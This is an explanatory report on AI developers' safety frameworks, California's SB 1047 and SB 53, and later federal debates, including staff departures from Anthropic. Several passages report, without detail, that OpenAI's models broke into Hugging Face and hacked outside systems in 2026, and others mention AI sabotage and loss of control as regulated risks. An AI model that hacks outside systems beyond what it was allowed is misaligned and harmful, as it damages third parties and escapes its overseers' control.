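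Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He gave up his equity to leave, and told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His reply suggests that Anthropic tolerates dissent, at least from senior people, but it is poor advertising for the safety program because he leads part of that program.

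Employees have also used this standing in politics, for instance by signing a statement supporting SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill.

### Should safety researchers join?

Some critics think a reputation for safety does harm by drawing talented people into building the technology they are worried about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On this view, researchers who would never have joined an ordinary technology company join Anthropic with a clear conscience, and their work helps it compete even if they don't intend it to.

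The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. Paul Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues published an early version in 2017 as a step towards safer systems. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that continued text into a helpful assistant, ChatGPT, whose success set off the commercial race. Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay, arguing that others would soon have found the method anyway and that it is hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems before solving the basic ones.

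Those who join argue that their presence changes what the company does. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. Someone in that job can affect how a model treats millions of people, which is hard to do from outside. When Anthropic launched the RSP, it made the related argument that access to the most advanced models had proved essential for developing new ways to manage their risks.

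Joe Benton decided to leave Anthropic's safety team for METR, where he could press all the companies at once. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading developer to invest too little in safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's at Hugging Face.

Researchers inside a company seem able to win changes that are easy for it to make, but it is much less clear that they can make it accept a long delay. Pressure from current and former staff helped end OpenAI's non-disparagement terms within weeks, though customers had shown no sign of demanding the change. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, despite having more safety-minded employees than perhaps any other developer.

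Employees' bargaining power also depends on how much the company needs them. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The company told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. If that continues, a threat to resign will put less pressure on Anthropic than it did when a few dozen people committed to its mission made up most of the company.

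## How were safety frameworks used in the fight over SB 1047?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow something like a safety framework. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Anthropic cited its RSP as evidence that such a law was practical and as a reason for the state to leave the details to companies. OpenAI opposed the bill without mentioning its Preparedness Framework. Wiener argued that the companies had already promised to do what the bill would require.

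### What the bill required

The bill changed several times. The Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee drew up a later version, which contained most of the provisions that companies fought over that summer. It applied to a model if training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

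Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for testing the model and preventing "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed on its own. The SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm. It also had to specify the tests, the conditions for shutting down the model, and the process for amending the plan. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

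Anthropic or OpenAI could have copied much of an SSP from its own framework, but the state and outside auditors would check the SSP. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' annual certifications, accredit auditors and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. From 2028 a developer would need an accredited auditor's certificate before using or releasing a covered model. The Attorney General could sue for up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Courts could also order a developer to shut down or delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

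The committee used the companies' own safety programs as an argument for the bill. It wrote that the requirements were not onerous, in part because they broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". The committee had no means of checking whether they did. Wiener gave another reason to turn voluntary practice into law. According to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), he told legislative hearings that nobody knew who would be running these companies in a year or five years, or what pressure for profit they would face.

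### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

The bill went next to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, that it did not support the bill as it stood. The company said it would support the bill if legislators adopted all its proposed amendments, and might if they adopted only some.

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, told Wicks that SSPs were "broadly similar in spirit" to the RSP, to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and to the policy of a smaller developer called Magic. Anthropic had by then applied the RSP to two major product launches and found it effective and "a reasonable burden" for any company that could afford to train a covered model. Dempsey added that without regulation, private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. His statements were useful to the bill's supporters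 because they came from a company that would have to comply.

But two launches were a limited test, because Anthropic had not yet released a model that it rated at AI Safety Level 3 and so had not had to put the RSP's more expensive safeguards into a product. Its experience showed that it was practical for a developer to run the tests and write up the results, but gave much less evidence of what a developer would do if the results called for a long delay.

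Dempsey then used the same experience to argue against letting the state decide what an SSP should contain. Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the RSP, yet applying it to a product for the first time still "uncovered many ambiguities". The policy was less than a year old, and Dempsey described such policies as "wet clay". He warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices, especially if they came from an agency with no experience building advanced models.

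The two arguments are compatible, since a company can find a safety plan worthwhile and still think that nobody knows enough to dictate one. But ambiguity can also be a reason for outside scrutiny. If only the company interprets an unclear rule, it may have to decide what the rule means just when a product launch depends on the answer.

Anthropic mainly opposed *pre-harm enforcement*, meaning penalties or court orders against a company for inadequate safeguards before any harm has occurred. It proposed replacing most of this with deterrence. Each developer of a covered model would have to publish a safety and security protocol (SSP) but could choose its contents. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or carry out its SSP, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the quality of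 the SSP would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor SSP had contributed to the catastrophe could share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

Suppose a developer's safety and security protocol (SSP) called for only one afternoon of tests on whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Under the June version of the bill, the Attorney General could have sued on the ground that so little testing gave no reasonable assurance of safety. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could not have objected as long as the developer ran those tests, reported them honestly and posed no imminent danger. But if a terrorist had later used the model to make a weapon, the limited testing would have counted against the developer in court.

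Dempsey defended this kind of liability by comparing AI models with laptops. A court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on it, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that, whereas a developer can train an AI model to refuse. Anthropic therefore accepted a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it, which many technology companies would have resisted.

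Liability alone gives a developer too little financial reason to prevent the largest disasters, the ones that most worried Anthropic, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $20 billion that contributed to $500 billion of damage would go bankrupt after paying for 4 percent of it. Compulsory insurance might help, but Anthropic did not propose it in July.

Many of Anthropic's other requests were about cost and practicality. For example, it wanted 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, because it thought a short deadline would distract the people handling the incident. Its whistleblower request had more to do with how well anyone could check a framework. Anthropic wanted the bill to protect employees who reported false statements about an SSP or failures to follow it, and argued that broader wording could encourage leaks of intellectual property for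 spurious reasons. An employee who thought the SSP itself was too weak would have gained no new protection.

### Which requests legislators adopted

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill in mid-August with extensive amendments. Wiener said the amendments addressed industry leaders' core concerns but did not "reflect 100% of the changes requested by all stakeholders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, summarized most of the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The final wording is in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

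| Anthropic's request in July | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main duties |
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Main civil penalties only for harm or an imminent threat; court orders still possible earlier |
| Make the SSP's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Have developers publish a redacted SSP | Adopted |
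| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Adopted |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not adopted; 72 hours remained |
| Limit whistleblower protection to matters concerning the SSP | Not adopted, though duties towards contractors became lighter |
| Remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Not adopted |

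Legislators also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the standard courts already apply in ordinary negligence cases, which requires the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. To decide whether a developer had met this standard, a court could consider whether the developer's SSP was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with similarly powerful models. One developer's safety framework could then have become evidence against another. This might have given companies a reason to match the best plan in the industry, although a mediocre plan would have looked acceptable if everyone else's was mediocre too.

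The final bill's penalties were in one way more lenient than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic had been willing to let the state enforce honesty about SSPs before any harm occurred. Under the final bill, the main civil penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and the Attorney General otherwise had to rely largely on court orders. Legislators also based the maximum penalty only on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that cost was $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

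The bill's auditing rules became stricter in some respects. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, and the state would have set binding rules for how auditors worked. But developers would still have written the safety and security protocols that the auditors checked. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, which defended the bill, stressed that developers would design the details of their own protocols. It also argued that existing law already required developers to take reasonable care.

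### Two letters on 21 August

Amodei wrote to Newsom six days after the amendments that the new bill seemed about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested (Anthropic, 2024). He judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that the company was not certain of this. He thought the burden on companies like his would be feasible.

Amodei's letter to the governor listed the requirement for safety and security protocols first among the bill's benefits. He wrote that some companies still had no such policy, that others had been vague about theirs, and that "nothing prevents companies from making misleading statements" about their policies or test results. He also thought transparency would help start a "race to the top". But he warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak practices and face nothing worse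 than public disapproval, which he called a "very soft incentive". Anthropic was using its own framework to win customers and staff, but if Amodei was right, those advantages are not enough to make a company write a good framework.

Amodei still worried that the state agency could influence SSPs through its rules for auditors, and that letting the Attorney General seek court orders before any harm occurred left room for overreach. He also complained that legislators had kept the 72-hour deadline, the checks on cloud customers and the broad whistleblower protections. He expected all this to be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously. He wrote that the federal government might in theory be better placed to handle threats to national security, but he feared that Congress would not act in time, since serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away.

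On the same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. He supported its aim of making advanced AI safe but wanted federal regulation instead. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons of mass destruction, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists (OpenAI, 2024). He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers might leave California.

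Kwon cited President Biden's executive order on AI, several bills in Congress, and the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other developers had made to the White House in July 2023 as evidence that the federal government was already acting. He wrote that the voluntary commitments reinforced OpenAI's existing practices, but he did not name the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published eight months earlier. He may have thought it irrelevant to a dispute about which government should regulate AI. Citing it would also have been awkward, because a company that already tests its models for catastrophic risks has a harder time arguing that a law requiring such tests is too burdensome.

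In his reply to OpenAI's opposition, quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Senator Wiener said SB 1047 asked large laboratories to "do what they’ve already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He also pointed out that a company could not escape the law by leaving California, because the law would apply to anyone doing business in the state.

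Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* also quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill". That was an overstatement, since Kwon had objected to making state officials responsible for enforcing SSPs. Wiener's point about testing was stronger, because OpenAI had already promised to test its models. But it had not promised to hire auditors under state rules, report incidents to the Attorney General or pay penalties. The bill would have let a court enforce a testing promise that OpenAI could otherwise revise. A developer could still have amended its SSP, but it would have had to publish any material change within 30 days and continue to take reasonable care.

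### Google, Meta and the trade associations

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. According to CalMatters, Google warned legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework in May, so Google, like OpenAI, opposed a bill requiring a kind of document it had already published.

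Meta had no framework yet, although it had promised at the Seoul summit in May to publish one. A month later its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist". In the letter, which the Washington Examiner quotes in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he argued that there were no benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for. Sherman and Dempsey both cited the immaturity of the science, but Anthropic concluded that developers should write their own plans and answer for the results, while Meta concluded that industry and governments should keep working out the standards together.

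Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, also objected that developers would become responsible for whatever other people did with a model after modifying it. It feared that companies would then stop sharing their models. The August amendments partly met this concern. Anyone who spent at least $10 million on computing power to retrain a covered model, and passed a threshold for the number of operations, would become its new developer. The original developer would remain responsible for smaller modifications, but only if its own model had caused or materially enabled the harm.

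Trade associations used voluntary safety programs more directly. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups told Assembly members that many of the companies it represented had signed the White House commitments because the country needed a national approach. After the bill passed, the coalition cited the commitments again when it asked Newsom for a veto. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer technology companies, told him that leading developers were working closely with the federal AI Safety Institute and called this a sensible way to make progress.

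This is *forestalling regulation*, which means adopting or citing a voluntary program so that lawmakers see less need for a binding rule. The chemical industry had similarly cited Responsible Care against a chemical security bill. The AI coalition was open to some regulation, and the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that it would support an executive order or a different bill the next year. But the White House commitments were a weak substitute for SB 1047. They included testing models before release, but they did not set danger thresholds as the frameworks did, and the government could not enforce them. The coalition also complained to Newsom about "unrealistic guarantees", although legislators had already replaced the bill's reasonable assurance standard with reasonable care.

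### What employees said

Some people who had worked under these voluntary procedures did not trust companies to follow them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI earlier that year, supported the bill partly because of its whistleblower protections. "I don’t think the company should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately," he said. He told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's internal safety rules required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

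The incident came before the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that its procedures had since improved. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to Kokotajlo's comments by saying that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues, but that protection depended on OpenAI honouring its own policy. Under SB 1047, employees could have gone to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about these protections, according to CalMatters, but Anthropic, the developer most favourable to the bill, had asked legislators to narrow them.

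Employees had influenced the bill before Kokotajlo spoke about it. The Assembly's privacy committee opened its June analysis with a passage from the open letter in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff asked for a right to warn the public. The signatories wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. The committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections shortly afterwards.

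After OpenAI announced its opposition, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, published a letter criticising the company and pointing out that Sam Altman, who had repeatedly called for AI regulation, was now opposing an actual bill. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, urged Newsom to sign. They considered it feasible and appropriate for developers to test their most powerful models for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. The signatories were a small, self-selected share of the companies' staff, so we can't infer from their statement what most employees thought. But they contradicted the claim that the bill was technically unworkable, and some of them worked for companies that were lobbying against it.

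### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 29 to 9 the next day. Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection was that the bill applied only to the most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it would apply stringent standards to even basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems could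 do, and cited the work of the federal AI Safety Institute and his own administration.

Newsom's concern about small models was reasonable. The final bill let the state update the computing power threshold but kept the $100 million minimum, so it would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train. But the veto left the expensive models uncovered too. His objection that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions makes little sense for catastrophic risks, because a model that one company uses to draft emails could still help someone else build a weapon.

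In his veto message, Governor Newsom did not mention the companies' frameworks or the White House commitments, or argue that voluntary programs made a law unnecessary. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. The business coalition had also attacked the size threshold and praised the federal institute's work, so its lobbying may have influenced him, but his message contains no direct evidence that the companies' voluntary programs did.

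Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and wished that Newsom's office had raised its criticisms in time to amend it. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the governor had overstated the bill's demands. In his view, they were mostly to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later.

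### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or make it workable?

People who wanted a regulator that could act before a disaster had good reason to think that Anthropic had weakened the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the proposed regulator, take away most of the state's power to challenge a poor SSP, and narrow the protections for whistleblowers. Legislators made the first change and much of the second. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. A law requiring every large developer to design its own safety framework would have cost Anthropic little, because it already had one, and would have left it in control of the contents.

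The concessions did not win over the bill's main opponents. OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the amendments, and the business coalition told legislators that no number of small changes could fix the bill. The bill's majority in the Senate also shrank between May and August, although heavy lobbying in those months could explain this.

Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic was trying to make the bill workable. Its July proposal included duties that no American law then imposed on AI developers, such as publishing an SSP and telling the truth about it. Anthropic also endorsed holding a developer liable for catastrophes that other people caused with its model. The June version of the bill would have required developers to send their SSPs to a state office, but the final version required them to publish redacted copies, as Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic told Wicks and Newsom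 that companies like it could manage the burden, while Google and OpenAI were warning that the bill would damage California's AI industry.

Groups other than Anthropic also influenced the amendments. Calvin attributed them to discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers. Startups had also complained about the pricing rules. CalMatters reported that Wiener had told an audience at Y Combinator, which funds startups, that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division.

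The August letter is the better guide to Anthropic's intentions because the company wrote it after legislators had turned down several of its requests. Anthropic had reserved the right to withhold its support if that happened, so a company that only wanted to stop the bill could have used the refusals as an excuse to oppose it. Amodei instead told Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm, though he never asked Newsom to sign it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) counted Anthropic and Elon Musk among the bill's cautious supporters.

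Anthropic's influence on the bill's text probably made little difference to the veto. Newsom objected most strongly to a threshold based on a model's size and cost, which Anthropic had accepted in both its letters.

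## How have developers cited their frameworks in lawmaking since SB 1047?

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide what goes in it. In the debates over SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and several federal bills, some people cited the companies' existing frameworks as a model for legislation. Others treated them as the most a law should require, or as a reason to have no new law.

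### What SB 53 requires

The bill grew out of a report by experts Newsom convened after the veto. Its main requirements apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must describe how they set danger thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, protect their models from theft and manage the risks of models they use only internally. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

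According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety frameworks. A developer would comply with this part of the law by publishing a framework that called for one afternoon of tests for biological weapons risks and then running those tests.

SB 53 is much stricter about honesty. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers are also forbidden to make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Dario Amodei had complained to Newsom in 2024 that nothing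 prevented companies from making misleading statements about their policies, and this rule fills that gap in California. The rule is not limited to official filings, so it could apply to a sales brochure or a letter to a legislator.

A large developer that breaks its own framework or the truthfulness rule can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). For the smallest company subject to all the duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

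Legislators weakened the bill in the summer of 2025 to meet its opponents' objections. The committee's analyses from July and September show the main changes.

| Provision | Earlier in 2025 | By September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue at which full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
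| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Loss of control that a developer must report | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | If it causes death or injury |

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the wording that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025, before the last change, OpenAI might have had to report the incident if Hugging Face had suffered financial damage.

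### Frameworks as a model for a law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments. Anthropic (2025) named the RSP as an example of what SB 53 would require and wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that many leading developers already followed, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their own safety and disclosure programs.

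Endorsing SB 53 required little compromise from Anthropic, because the bill closely resembles the alternative to SB 1047 that the company had proposed in July 2024, including its 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents.

But Anthropic also asked California to go further. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some dangerous models. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, although legislators had just removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covered. In 2024 Anthropic had been much more worried about giving officials too much discretion.

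Shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it offers California as its legal framework. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic said the RSP, which it had cited to legislators as evidence, would remain a separate, voluntary policy describing what it considers best practice, even where this differs from the law.

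Anthropic wrote that because of SB 53, developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped its own promise to pause training from its voluntary policy. SB 53 would have allowed the same change even in a compliance framework, as long as the company published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes such changes public and leaves customers, staff and legislators to decide whether to object.

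### Frameworks as a ceiling

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept other commitments in place of compliance with the state's own rules. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or had a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test its models for capabilities relevant to national security.

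The two alternatives were very different. Lehane described the European code as having requirements similar to those California was considering, so a company that followed it would already be doing much of the same work. But he set no minimum for what the federal agreement had to include, so a developer might have satisfied California by letting an agency run some tests, without publishing a framework or promising to follow one.

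Lehane mainly argued that federal agencies can carry out tests that no state can, because some tests require classified information and national security expertise. This is true, but it has little bearing on SB 53, which does not ask the state to test models. Legislators did not adopt his proposal in that form. The committee's September analysis mentions only a power for the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions.

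Trade associations also resisted the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes to the bill.

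Companies made most of their objections privately, in Senator Wiener's office, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They objected to needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The first two objections were weak by September, because the bill let developers redact trade secrets and use their existing system cards as transparency reports.

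The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates developers of the most advanced models, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A company could comply with both states' deadlines by always meeting the shorter one, but compliance would cost more if dozens of states each wrote their own definitions and forms.

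By 2026 OpenAI was supporting state laws and trying to keep them alike. Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism," in which several states pass matching laws and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. Gizmodo, citing Politico, described a state-by-state lobbying effort that had reached Illinois, where OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a bill requiring outside audits. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists the essential elements as a published framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warned states against "policy creep" beyond this list and "mission creep" into technical reviews and national security.

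This argument uses the existing framework to limit further regulation, on the grounds that a state that requires one has done most of its job. The proposed limit already went beyond SB 53, which doesn't require audits, and OpenAI supported further requirements after the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, it asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In September, it endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, protections for children and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them.

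Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but left out that the company had lobbied against the bill in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that lobbying in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

OpenAI has favored looser rules on liability. It backed a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, and its representative again warned of a patchwork of state laws. In its own proposal for a federal law, OpenAI says there should be no "blanket safe harbors". A limit on liability need not be a blanket one. But developers choose what their frameworks contain, and a framework offers less protection if the developer also owes less when it fails.

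OpenAI has praised state safety laws, but its president, Greg Brockman, has personally funded Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in the race for governor of Florida. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that the money is Brockman's and not the company's, and that the two positions are compatible if the concern is which rules a state adopts. Still, a legislator who hears OpenAI's praise may wonder whether Brockman's money will be used against those who write stricter laws.

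### The argument over federal preemption

*Federal preemption* means that a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The company published it on 2 June, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) noted in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

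The blueprint goes well beyond SB 53. Developers would have to be audited yearly, and once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would need a federal evaluation before public release. But CAISI's role would be only to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also work with developers, among others, to develop ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Regulators need the companies' knowledge for this, but the arrangement would give companies some influence over the standards the government used to judge them.

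The states would get a stronger national rule than most of them have, but they could no longer write a stricter one themselves. Whether this trade is good for them depends on what Congress passes, and a company that wants preemption has an interest in keeping the national rule modest.

Anthropic also wants a national standard and has used the same evidence to argue for it. Its proposal to Congress would require large developers to publish a framework and would make it illegal to lie about following it. But in 2025 it cited the RSP in support of a state law, arguing that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The existence of similar company frameworks supports either approach, because it makes a single national rule easier to write and also lets a state require a framework without asking developers to invent something new.

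OpenAI left the Preparedness Framework out of its 2024 letter against SB 1047, but cited it more openly as Congress took up AI regulation. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that the framework required OpenAI to slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard, and that the company had already done so. He also said that voluntary commitments were not enough, and urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI was also lobbying privately while Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune negotiated over a bill.

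Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already put forward a proposal in the House. In July, Lehane called it a "productive step forward" but did not endorse all of it. Obernolte's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would put the development and release of advanced models under federal oversight.

In September Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not name a federal bill. We therefore can't tell from the company's call for mandatory rules which of the proposals then taking shape in Congress it would accept.

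### Self-policing as a reason for no law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. He argued for relying on the companies, telling reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Earlier that day he had promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

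Under the accord, each company promises to maintain internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. A year earlier, California's legislators had removed outside audits from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents. The accord includes audits but sets no penalty for companies that fail to carry them out.

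The signatories and officials disagreed about what the accord was for. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text is compatible with both views, since it says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Trump's praise came just after The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

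The administration had sometimes acted on safety itself rather than leaving it to the companies. In June it used export controls to remove Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In August it reportedly finished a voluntary framework for advanced models but declined to publish it, so the public could not check whether a company was following it.

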